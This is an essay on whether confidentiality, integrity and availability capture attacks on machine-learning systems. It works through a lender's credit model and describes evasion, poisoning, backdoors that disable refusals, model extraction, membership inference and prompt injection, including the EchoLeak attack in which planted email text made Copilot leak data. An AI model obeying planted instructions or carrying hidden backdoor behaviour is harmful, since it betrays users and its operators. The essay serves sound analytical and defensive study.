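# Confidentiality, integrity and availability in AI security, and what they leave out about privacy and fairness

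## What do confidentiality, integrity and availability mean?

Computer security means protecting computers and the information on them from people who would misuse them. For about half a century, specialists have defined its goal as confidentiality, integrity and availability, together called the triad or "CIA triad". The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) sets out all three. Confidentiality means controlling who gets to read information. Integrity means that information and programs change only in a specified and authorised way. Availability means that authorised users can keep reaching the information and resources they need. Laws, international standards and the scores that rank software flaws by severity all build on the triad. Lundgren and Möller (2017), in *Defining Information Security*, call it the dominant definition in the literature, though they note that some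 theorists treat it as a list of goals rather than a definition.

How much each property matters depends on what people use a system for. The committee's example was a typesetting machine, which needs confidentiality when a company prints trade secrets on it, integrity when a government prints laws, and availability when a newspaper has to come out every day. A telephone exchange can lose an occasional billing record without lasting harm, but if someone corrupts its control programs, it may stop connecting calls.

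### The word "authorised"

When a computer sat in one room and ran one job at a time, its owner could protect it by locking the door. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, often from distant terminals, so a locked door was no longer enough. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, organised an early public discussion of the problem. His paper *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) dealt with accidents and deliberate attempts that give information to "unauthorized parties". Ware used "security" for classified military information and "privacy" for sensitive information that belonged to a company or a civilian agency. In both cases, the concern was that a file would reach someone who had no permission to see it. Ware took this sense of "private" from a dictionary and said he hoped for terms with fewer connotations.

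That is quite different from what privacy means today, which is people's interest in how others collect, infer, use and pass on information about them. Ware expected the owner of a file to decide how much protection to buy by weighing the value of the information against the threat as the owner saw it. The person the file describes has no say in that decision. Ware did notice that harmless facts can become sensitive in bulk. He thought the names of individual employees probably reveal nothing sensitive, but that a company might well restrict the complete staff file. He also linked the "big brother" fears then circulating in Congress to the sheer volume of data.

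Ware later chaired a task force on protecting classified information in shared machines and edited its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), which the Pentagon kept classified until 1975. The task force described a deliberate penetration as a covert attempt to get information out of a system, to make the system work to the intruder's advantage, or to make it unreliable or unusable for its legitimate operator. Getting information out breaches confidentiality, and making the system unusable breaches availability. Making it work to the intruder's advantage is wider than integrity in the classical sense, because a computer can serve an intruder without anyone altering a file. The task force also wanted to ration the machine's capacity so that an intruder could seize only a fixed share.

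In *The Evolution of Information Security Goals from the 1960s to today*, Cherdantseva and Hilton (2012) judge that the task force and Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) still focused mainly on preventing disclosure, because both were concerned with classified government files.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the three categories equal standing. They credited the scheme to specialists such as Anderson, and defined three kinds of violation:

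- **Unauthorised release.** Someone without permission reads information and takes advantage of it. Saltzer and Schroeder included the unauthorised use of a proprietary program. They also noted that the category sometimes stretches to "traffic analysis", where an intruder sees only the pattern of use and infers some of the content from it.
- **Unauthorised modification.** Someone without permission changes stored information, whether or not they can read it.
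- **Unauthorised denial of use.** An intruder stops an authorised user from reading or changing information. Crashing the system counts, and so does "firing a bullet into a computer".

The definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability all depend on the word "unauthorised". Saltzer and Schroeder explain that an act is unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, whether or not the software permits it. Copying a customer file can therefore be a routine backup or a breach, depending on whether that person wants the copy made.

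The intruder may therefore be an ordinary user with a valid password. The National Research Council committee cited a survey of 178 US federal agencies by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, that found 34 known breaches of systems holding personal information in 1988 and 1989. In 30 of them, authorized users looked at records they had no permission to see.

Lundgren and Möller also question the word "authorised", using a thought experiment about Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency. They suppose that Snowden had valid permission to read every document he collected. They argue that, by the triad's definition, nothing has gone wrong until he gives the documents to an outsider, even if he collected them in order to leak them. They find this hard to believe, since the agency would surely say that its security had already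 failed. A defender of the triad can answer that the agency never wanted anyone to collect documents for that purpose, so the collecting was unauthorised. I think this answer works only if "authorised" refers to the controller's wishes and not to the permissions in the system, and nobody else's wishes count under either meaning.

Saltzer and Schroeder treated privacy separately. They defined it as a socially defined ability of a person or organisation to decide whether, when and to whom information about them is released, and they confined their paper to mechanisms that help to achieve it. But they listed credit bureaus among the systems that need protection, and they mentioned two problems that permission lists handle badly. The first is controlling information after its release. A client who gives income details to a tax adviser does not want them to reach a firm that compiles mailing lists,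 but few systems of the time could enforce such a limit. The second is inference. A system may show users only the averages of a file of salaries, but a user may still work out something about individuals by statistical tests.

In 2014, Congress defined information security for federal agencies as protection against unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, to provide integrity, confidentiality and availability (section 3552 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*). The word "unauthorized" in the opening clause applies to the rest of the definition, although the clause on integrity uses the looser word "improper". An earlier version, in the U.S. Code (2012), included authentication as a fourth property, and the security consultant Donn Parker proposed a list of six.

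In the ISO wording that Lundgren and Möller use, confidentiality and availability depend on authorisation, but integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". A credit file that lists a wrong debt therefore lacks integrity, even if an authorised clerk entered the debt by mistake. On the classical reading, the mistake would not breach integrity if the clerk had followed the rules.

The American definition of confidentiality also covers "means for protecting personal privacy and proprietary information", but only as a way of preserving "authorized restrictions" on access and disclosure. It therefore protects people only where a restriction exists. *A Survey of Data Security* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same statutory wording and concludes that privacy takes more than secrecy. Encryption and access controls can hide personal data from outsiders, but they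 do not determine what data an organisation may collect about people or who it may share that data with.

### Assets, adversaries and threat models

An asset is anything a defender wants to protect, such as a database, a program or a working service. An adversary is someone who tries to make a system violate one of its security properties. A threat model is the defender's statement of which adversaries to expect, what they want, what they can reach and what they know.

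Defenders need a threat model because security is a negative requirement. As Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, the aim is to prevent all unauthorised use, so to prove success a designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. A threat model narrows the task enough that someone can check it.

The National Research Council committee wrote that planning for malice needs "a model of a real adversary, not … a probabilistic model of nature". It illustrated the difference with two policies for the availability of a computer terminal. Under the first, the average terminal must be down for less than ten minutes a month, which is 99.98 per cent uptime. An engineer can test that against failure rates. Under the second, nothing that an ordinary user types may cause the system to stop serving another user. This policy names a threat, a malicious or incompetent user, rather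 than a failure rate. It does not protect against someone who cuts the telephone line, so the defender has to write a separate policy for that.

The triad can apply without an adversary. The Defense Science Board task force counted accidental disclosure through faulty hardware as a vulnerability, and the 1991 committee included policies against errors and omissions under integrity. But a defender who starts by asking who might attack will tend to overlook harms that nobody intended.

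### A lender's credit model

Suppose a lender trains a credit model on the records of 100,000 past customers and scores new applicants through an online interface. Each record holds facts about a customer, such as income, debts and address, and whether the customer repaid. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples like these instead of rules a programmer writes.

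Call the facts about customer *i* xᵢ and the outcome yᵢ. The model is a formula f with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, written θ. Training means searching for the θ that makes the average error over all the customers small:

(1/100,000) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here L is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from what the customer did. The training program computes the predictions, measures the errors, adjusts θ slightly to reduce them, and repeats. When a new applicant submits details x, the interface returns the score f(x; θ).

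An adversary can go after four parts of this system:

- The training data are the 100,000 records. An adversary can steal them, or alter them before training.
- The parameters are the numbers in θ. An adversary can copy them or overwrite them.
- The queries are the details that applicants submit. An adversary can apply like anyone else and choose what to submit.
- The outputs are the scores. An adversary can collect them and study them.

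The lender can put the training data and the parameters behind passwords, but not the interface, which has to be open to strangers. Each record has some effect on θ, and θ determines every score, so a stranger without access to the database still receives numbers computed from it, much like the user who sees only average salaries. Roy and colleagues find openings for both accidents and attacks at every stage, from collecting and preparing data through training and testing to deployment.

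Specialists in attacks on machine learning still use threat models, but they have changed some of the wording. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The OECD summary of that taxonomy lists availability, integrity and privacy as the properties an attacker may seek to violate. Older lists had confidentiality instead of privacy. Slides by NIST's Apostol Vassilev describe an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, which an attacker might do without changing any stored data.

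The lender can also suffer breaches that involve no machine learning. A thief breaches confidentiality by using an employee's stolen password to copy the customer database. A clerk breaches integrity by changing a friend's record from "defaulted" to "repaid". Someone breaches availability by flooding the interface with junk requests, so that genuine applicants get no answer all afternoon.

Each of these acts is a breach because the lender did not want it to happen. The customers and applicants may also suffer, but their wishes are not part of the definition. The National Research Council committee recognized this limit in 1991, when it called protecting information from the owner of the system "a totally different problem".

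The lender might invade its customers' privacy, or treat some groups of applicants unfairly, while confidentiality, integrity and availability all remain intact. If so, a system could pass every security test based on these three properties and still wrong the people whose data it holds and whose applications it decides.

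## How do attacks on machine-learning systems fit the three categories?

Researchers began sorting attacks on learning systems by security property in the mid-2000s, when they were mostly worried about spam filters and intrusion detectors. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of a detector that labels each piece of network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. It classifies attacks by how they influence the detector, how specific their target is, and which security property they violate. A "causative" attack interferes with what the detector learns, while an "exploratory" one probes the detector after training. The attacker may aim to get one particular intrusion past the detector, or any intrusion at all.

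They recognised only two properties, integrity and availability. An integrity attack makes the detector label an intrusion as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, in both directions, that the detector becomes effectively unusable and the administrator may switch it off. The difference is partly one of degree, because a few false alarms are a nuisance but a great many amount to an availability attack. The errors can also be aimed at particular people. If someone corrupted a lender's records so that its model refused everyone who works at a certain factory, those workers would have lost the service, even though the interface still answered them promptly.

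Barreno and colleagues had no confidentiality category, though they knew that a detector gives information away. They pointed out that an adversary can use replies such as "request denied" to map out what the system accepts, and that someone who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. But they treated this probing as reconnaissance for a later attack, and "information hiding" as a defence against it.

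By 2016 researchers were also worrying about models trained on patient records and models that were valuable property. In the survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used the full triad, added privacy as a fourth goal, and noticed that the four fall into pairs. Attacks on confidentiality and privacy extract information about the model or its training data, while attacks on integrity and availability change the model's output. The goals in each pair differ mainly in what is at stake. For example, copying a trading firm's model breaches confidentiality and recovering a patient's record from a medical model breaches privacy, but the methods are similar. In the same passage, Papernot and colleagues later count only three risks (integrity, availability and privacy), so confidentiality was already starting to be absorbed into privacy.

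Papernot and colleagues also called availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". The lender's model is a formula, f(x; θ), and a formula cannot go offline. The server that computes it can fail, as can a process that depends on the answer. Papernot and colleagues give the example of images that make a self-driving car stop at once and so block a motorway. The car's vision model still returns outputs, but a wrong output is an integrity failure in the model and also makes the road unavailable to other drivers.

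### The current American taxonomy

The taxonomy that NIST publishes now is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It has one part for predictive systems, such as the credit model, and another for generative systems, which produce text or images. Its main categories are these:

- **Availability breakdown** is deliberate interference that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services.
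- **Integrity violation** is deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise** is the leaking of restricted or proprietary information, including training data and the model's parameters.
- **Misuse enablement** means getting round the technical restrictions that an owner has put on a system's use. It applies only to generative systems.

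The third category, privacy, is broader than its name suggests. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional security term is confidentiality, and explain that machine-learning specialists have tended to use "privacy" for both stolen models and exposed personal data. Copying a company's model parameters therefore counts as a privacy compromise, even if the parameters reveal nothing about any person.

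Misuse is newer than the other three goals, and its scope has changed. An earlier edition had a category called "abuse", which GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* describes as repurposing a system through instructions planted in material it reads. The 2025 edition's index lists that technique under the other three goals. Misuse now mostly concerns users who want something the developer has told the model to refuse.

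NIST released a draft of another edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft sorts attacks much as earlier editions did. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on agents, which are systems that take actions such as browsing or running programs, and the draft includes a separate index for them.

### Evasion

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Treat the lender's output as a decision, approve or refuse, and suppose that the model refuses an applicant with details x. The attacker looks for the smallest change r that reverses the decision:

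minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r; θ) = t and x + r ∈ D

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change, t is the output the attacker wants, and D is the set of inputs the system accepts. For a photograph, D contains every possible setting of the pixels, and a small r may be invisible to a person. For a loan application, D is much narrower because the form rejects a negative age and the applicant cannot rewrite a repayment history that comes from a credit bureau.

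Evasion nearly reverses the training procedure. The lender trains the model by adjusting θ to reduce the error on fixed customer details, while the attacker holds θ fixed and uses the same calculus to adjust the details until they produce an error. Papernot and colleagues describe a shortcut from the 2010s that moves every feature a small fixed distance in whichever direction raises the error. It made a model close to the best of its day misclassify 89.4 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits. Another method changed only 4 per cent of the features on average and produced the attacker's chosen class 97 per cent of the time.

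Accurate models are vulnerable to this because accuracy is an average. Learning theory guarantees that a model's average error will be small on inputs drawn from the same source as its training data, but the model can still be badly wrong about inputs that almost never occur. Attackers search for these inputs, which ordinary customers rarely submit.

An attacker who knows the model's parameters θ can search directly for an input that fools it. An attacker who does not know them can often train a substitute model on similar data, find an input that fools the substitute, and try it on the real model. The attacker does not always need to control the digital input. Researchers fooled an object recogniser with photographs of printed images, and a face recogniser with patterned spectacle frames.

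Papernot and colleagues classify evasion as an attack on integrity, as does the NIST taxonomy. Yet the attacker changes only their own loan application and leaves the lender's database, model parameters and software as they were.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning happens earlier, before or during training. The attacker inserts or alters training records, which the lender's own program then learns from, or changes the model itself. How much the attacker can achieve depends partly on the share of the data they control. Papernot and colleagues recount a theoretical result that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε if an adversary can corrupt more than ε/(1 + ε) of the data. For a guarantee of 90 per cent accuracy, ε is 0.1, so the limit is about 9.1 per cent of the data, or roughly 9,090 of the lender's 100,000 records.

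That is a limit on what a defender can guarantee in the worst case, not the number of records an attacker needs. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, told the agency that an attacker can mount a poisoning attack with "a few dozen training samples", GovCIO Media reported. In a 2018 experiment, researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8 per cent to a dataset for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the recommended dose changed by about 75 per cent for half the patients.

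The category a poisoning attack falls into depends on the attacker's aim. NIST's taxonomy classifies it as an availability attack if the aim is to make the model useless to everyone. It is an integrity attack if the aim is narrower, such as getting one particular loan approved. The index lists "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker cannot choose the labels on the poisoned records, under both categories. An attacker can also make the model unfair by choosing which group of people the errors will affect. The attacker may alter the records in much the same way in all these cases.

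A backdoor is a form of poisoning that has no effect until a particular feature appears in an input. The attacker plants training records that share a rare feature, such as an odd spelling of an employer's name, and labels them all "repaid". The model learns to associate that spelling with repayment. It behaves normally in tests because no test application contains the spelling, but it later approves anyone who uses it. For a predictive model, the attacker usually has to influence both the training data and a later input.

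Backdoors in a predictive model count as integrity attacks. In generative systems they can fall into several categories, because the hidden behaviour can be almost anything. NIST's index also lists them under privacy, and Vassilev and colleagues describe trigger phrases that switch off a model's refusals, which is misuse. Developers often build on models that someone else has trained, and researchers have found backdoors that survive both further training and attempts to make the model safer.

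Of these attacks, tampering with a finished model most resembles a conventional breach of integrity. Poisoning, however, can be done without altering anything the victim owns. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves. If the domain registration for one of those addresses lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and put up new content, which they are entitled to do as the site's owner. An ordinary integrity check still helps, because the publisher can supply a cryptographic hash of each original page and the developer can discard any page that no longer matches. The check does not detect a page that was already malicious when the publisher first listed it.

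### Model extraction and energy-latency attacks

Model extraction recovers a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers. If the lender's score were a weighted sum of 20 facts plus a constant, an attacker could submit 21 suitably varied applications and solve the resulting equations for the 21 unknown numbers. Real models are more complicated, so the attacker may need many more queries or settle for an imitation that usually gives the same answer. In 2016 researchers recovered a credit-risk model hosted by BigML, a machine-learning service, with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. Researchers later attacked commercial language models and recovered one layer of the parameters and the width of the network, which the companies had not disclosed, but not the whole model.

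This is clearly a loss of confidentiality, since the lender wanted to keep θ secret. NIST classifies it under privacy, along with membership inference and training-data extraction, which target the customers' information rather than the company's.

Energy-latency attacks are the simplest to place, and NIST classifies them under availability. Some inputs take a model much more computation than others, and an attacker can submit these to slow the service down or run up its bill. The attacker needs only the ability to send queries. The result is similar to flooding a website with junk traffic, but a few carefully chosen queries may be enough, so limiting the number of requests gives less protection.

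### Prompt injection

An assistant built on a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request, and often relevant emails, web pages or files as a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of such systems to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database and the database executes it as a command.

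In direct prompt injection, the user types something that overrides the company's instructions to the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the overriding text in something the assistant will read later. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user, who has done nothing unusual.

Prompt injection can serve every attacker goal in the NIST taxonomy. Planted text can make an assistant less available by setting it a long, pointless task before it answers, or by convincing it that it is not allowed to search the web. It can violate integrity by making the assistant give a false summary or call the wrong tool. It can also extract the company's instructions or a user's documents, which NIST counts as a privacy compromise. A user can misuse a model by "jailbreaking" it, that is, getting it to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. The index in the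 NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, and lists indirect prompt injection separately under the first three. NIST warned in June 2025 that the page where the index begins contains an error, but the body of the report also describes prompt injections of all four kinds.

An attack can violate some of the three properties without violating all of them, as a case from 2025 shows. In June of that year, the firm Aim Security published a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the assistant would retrieve the email, follow the instructions,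 and put confidential information into a web address. The employee's browser would load that address automatically, which sent the information to the outsider. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said that no customers had been affected, so this was a demonstration against a widely used product and not a known theft.

EchoLeak broke confidentiality, because information reached someone the company had not authorized to see it. It also broke integrity as NIST defines it, because Copilot followed an outsider's instructions. It did not break integrity in the classical sense, since no email, file or program changed. Availability was unaffected, and the employee may well have found Copilot's answer useful. Each step was permitted on its own. Outsiders may send email, and Copilot had the employee's permission to read the files.

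The categories can still be valid when one attack falls into four of them, because the triad describes results, whereas "prompt injection" describes a method. Vassilev and colleagues say that they repeat some attacks because one technique can serve several goals. Ordinary software has the same overlap: an attacker who can run any program on someone's laptop can read, change or delete the files. The harm an attacker can do by prompt injection depends largely on what the assistant has permission to do. A chatbot with no tools can mislead its user, and one that can also read and send mail can leak the user's secrets.

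Misuse is harder to fit into the triad. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, the service stays up and the developer loses no secrets. On a literal reading of NIST's definition, this is an integrity violation, because the system has performed against its developer's objectives and done what the attacker wanted. But on that reading, integrity would cover almost any unwelcome output that someone obtained on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues associate integrity violations in generative systems with the trust that people place in the output. In this case, the would-be poisoner is not deceived, and the person in danger may never have used the system. A separate category for misuse therefore makes sense, though adding one means that the original three were not enough.

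### Attackers with permission

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) keeps the classical definitions, which depend on who is authorised. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard wrote it for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, who in the team's experience tended to think of every attack on a model as a familiar one such as data theft. The paper lists 11 kinds of deliberate attack and states whether each one "violates traditional technological notion of access/authorization".

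The paper classifies seven of the 11 attacks as involving no unauthorized access: altered queries, poisoning, model inversion (recovering private features from a model's answers), membership inference, model stealing, reprogramming a model for another task, and adversarial objects in the physical world. The reasoning is much the same for each. The attacker needs no special privileges and sends queries through the ordinary interface, as any customer would. Poisoning can work this way too. In 2016, people with ordinary Twitter accounts corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, by talking to it. The four attacks that do involve unauthorized access rely on a malicious supplier, a model tampered with during download, or an ordinary software exploit.

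| Attack | Category in Vassilev and colleagues | Does it violate access, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | No |
| Poisoning of training data | Availability or integrity | No |
| Backdoor | Integrity; for generative systems also privacy | Yes, when a malicious supplier plants it |
| Model extraction | Privacy | No |
| Energy-latency | Availability | Not listed |
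| Prompt injection | All four | Not listed |

The verdicts are tentative. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that "it feels like" the attacker is not misusing the system, and the word "technological" limits the claim to what the software permits. Even so, the verdicts conflict with the definitions a few pages earlier, where integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system. According to the table, an altered query compromises integrity, even though the attacker has violated no access rule and has modified nothing except the query.

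Saltzer and Schroeder's broader test, which treats an act as unauthorised if the controller does not want it, removes some of the difficulty. The lender let strangers ask for scores but never wanted anyone to reconstruct its formula from them, so model extraction is an unauthorised release of information. Poisoning is also unauthorised, because the lender did not want those records to shape θ. The test does not cover evasion, even if the lender objects strongly to what the applicant did, because Saltzer and Schroeder define unauthorised modification as a change to stored information, and evasion leaves all the stored information intact. Anyone who applies the classical triad consistently would therefore have to say that evasion violates none of the three properties.

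### What integrity came to mean

Nearly all specialists still classify evasion as an attack on integrity, but they have changed what integrity means. The term used to concern who had changed the system, and it now concerns whether the system still does what it is for. Barreno and colleagues tied integrity attacks to intrusions that the detector misses, and Papernot and colleagues tied them to outputs "of the adversary's choosing". NIST's 2025 definition requires the system to misperform against its intended objectives and does not mention authorisation.

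The new meaning of integrity has a precedent in the Pentagon's 1970 task force, which described intruders who make a system work to their advantage. That description fits an evader rather well. The new meaning is also more useful to the lender, which loses the same money whether a fraudster changes the model's parameters or finds an application that the model handles badly.

NIST's wording also fixes a fault in the 2016 version, which would count it as an attack when an honest applicant fills in the form hoping for approval, because the applicant is trying to get an output of their own choosing. NIST excludes this case by adding that the system must misperform.

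Classical integrity is much easier to check than whether a model meets its intended objectives. A lender that scores applicants with a model can store a fingerprint of the parameter file and compare it every night. If the fingerprint matches, nobody has altered the parameters. But the lender trained the model because it could not write down a rule for recognising good customers, so it has no rule to check the scores against. It finds out whether a loan was a mistake only when the borrower stops paying, and even then the default may have been bad luck.

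Some cases are also hard to classify. For example, an applicant who has read that lenders prefer low card balances might pay off a credit card the week before applying, deliberately changing x to improve the score. If the debt is gone for good, the score reflects a real change and the model has not misperformed. If the applicant borrowed the money from a cousin and will return it days later, the score is misleading, although every figure on the form is accurate. Whether this counts as "deliberate interference" depends on what the lender intended its model to reward, and the lender may never have decided that.

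NIST's definition covers only deliberate interference. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

### Is tricking a model hacking?

The doubt about authorisation is also a legal one in the United States. The main federal statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo and colleagues asked how the act applies to machine learning. Some of them had shown that altering a stop sign could make an image classifier mistake it for a speed-limit sign. Someone who fools a driverless car this way on a public road endangers lives but does not break into the car's computer in the usual sense. Calo and colleagues worried that a broad reading of the law could put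 researchers who test models at legal risk, and that a narrow one could leave companies with little reason to make their models hard to fool.

The Supreme Court narrowed the access rule in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used a valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's policy. The Court held, six to three, that this did not exceed authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, not by having a bad reason for looking at information they are entitled to obtain. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Van Buren's search was still plainly unauthorised in Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, because the department did not want it.

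That reasoning favours the attackers in Siva Kumar and colleagues' seven categories. The lender's gate is up for anyone who wants a score. The lender would object to someone sending 1,150 applications to reconstruct the formula, but the Court set purpose aside. However, the Court declined to decide whether a gate has to be technical or can also be a term in a contract or policy, so a lender whose terms forbid automated queries might still argue that its gate was down.

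*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Siva Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert, had predicted a narrow ruling. Lower courts disagreed at the time, so the same experiment on a commercial model might be lawful in one part of the country and not in another. The paper welcomed a narrow ruling, arguing that security improves when researchers can probe systems without fear of prosecution. The ruling did not remove that fear. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argued that AI companies' terms of service still discourage independent testing, because researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. It asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research.

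Prompt injection of the EchoLeak kind is much closer to ordinary hacking. An outsider who used it in a real attack would get the assistant to fetch files from an account they had no access to. *Van Buren* offers little guidance on this, because it concerned a man using his own login.

An attacker who evades a model may obtain no information, but the same statute separately punishes anyone who knowingly transmits information or commands to a computer and so intentionally causes "damage without authorization". It defines damage as "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. A doctored loan application leaves the lender's model unchanged, so it impairs nothing under the classical meaning of integrity, though it may well impair the model's integrity under NIST's meaning. Congress wrote the statute's definition of damage in the 1990s, when an attacker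 who wanted to impair a program's integrity generally had to change the program.

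## Is it a breach of confidentiality when a model reveals its training data?

Someone who queries the lender's model may be less interested in the scores than in the 100,000 customers whose records it was trained on. The model's answers may reveal something about those customers even if nobody breaks into the customer database. Whether that is a breach of confidentiality depends partly on how much models reveal about their training data, which researchers have measured much more carefully since 2025.

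### Why models memorise

A model memorises a training record when its parameters hold information specific to that record, not just patterns that many records share. Neural networks have ample capacity for this. Vassilev and colleagues note that they can memorise even randomly chosen data.

Good training does not necessarily prevent memorisation, because memorising old customers' records can help the lender's model predict what new applicants will do. Suppose that one of the 100,000 customers is a lighthouse keeper who gets paid twice a year. The records of salaried customers are a poor guide to how such a person repays, so when a second lighthouse keeper applies, the best evidence is what the first one did. Vitaly Feldman proved that when data contain many rare cases, a learning program has to memorise some of its training labels to come close to the lowest possible error on new cases. The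 program cannot distinguish useful rare cases from flukes, so it memorises both.

Repetition matters too, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) lists it among the clearest predictors of memorisation in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) quotes earlier estimates ranging from 0.1 to 10 per cent for the share of training sequences that these models memorise. The estimates vary so widely partly because researchers test for memorisation in different ways, and some tests miss a lot of it.

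### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was used also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. In the lender's case, the attacker learns that someone borrowed money.

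Researchers define success with a game:

1. A referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a record at random from the training data. On tails, the referee picks a similar record that the lender never used.
2. The attacker sees the record and may query the model.
3. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member".

Two rates measure the attacker's performance over many rounds. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. An attacker who guesses at random has equal rates, and one who always answers "member" scores 100 per cent on both.

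The simplest attack uses the penalty L from the training formula. Training lowers L on the 100,000 records, so the attacker answers "member" whenever L is below some threshold. This can wrongly flag records that are easy for any model to predict. The record of a well-paid customer with no debts who repaid on time will have a low L whether or not the lender trained on it.

Membership inference is older than its use on neural networks. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile can work out from a study's published averages whether that person took part. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to machine learning and addressed the problem of easy records. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target. Because they chose the shadow models' training data, they could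 see how a model's answers differ between records it was trained on and other records. They trained another program to recognise that difference in the target's answers. Their targets included models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and one of their datasets held hospital discharge records.

Membership inference results on large language models looked strong for a while, but many of the tests were faulty. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark whose members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members were articles from after the start of 2023. Because writing changes over six years, a simple classifier that counted words, with no access to the language model, caught 94.7 per cent of the members at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, far better than any published attack on the benchmark.

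To make a fair test, Wang and colleagues used models whose developers had published both the order of the training data and copies of the model saved partway through training. They counted text that a saved copy had already processed as members and text it had not yet processed as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups differ in no other way. Wang and colleagues tried six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

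Those attacks take little computation, so they might have failed only because nobody had tried hard enough. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models, each with between 10 million and a billion parameters, to run a refined version of the shadow-model attack. For each text, they tested whether the target model more closely resembled models that had trained on the text or models that had not.

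They reported the result as an AUC, the chance that a random member of the training data gets a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In realistic training conditions, with one pass through the data, the attack clearly beat chance but never reached 0.7. Its AUC was only 0.553 on the largest model. The attack worked better when a model was trained on its data more than once. Its AUC was 0.620 on a small model trained once on a whole dataset, and 0.744 on the same design trained twice on half the data.

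Even this attack had to estimate what the target would have been like without the text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided that estimate in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They started from OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and their exact order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert. Then they repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with the chosen documents in place. The institute's own model had been trained on the same data apart from the substitutions, so they could use it as a near-perfect version of the model without the inserted documents, which no real attacker would have.

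For documents inserted once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent the attack identified only 3.8 per cent of the members. A better statistic raised that to 8.8 per cent, and separate thresholds for each type of document raised it to 31.4 per cent. Attacks that used no comparison model stayed close to chance.

A low false positive rate matters because most people are not in any given training set. Suppose an attacker targeting the lender correctly identified 3.8 per cent of customers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. If the attacker tested 10,000 residents of a town, 100 of them customers, the attack would correctly name about four customers and wrongly name 99 other people. In the coin-flip game, where half of the records are members, about four out of five of the same attacker's "member" answers would be right.

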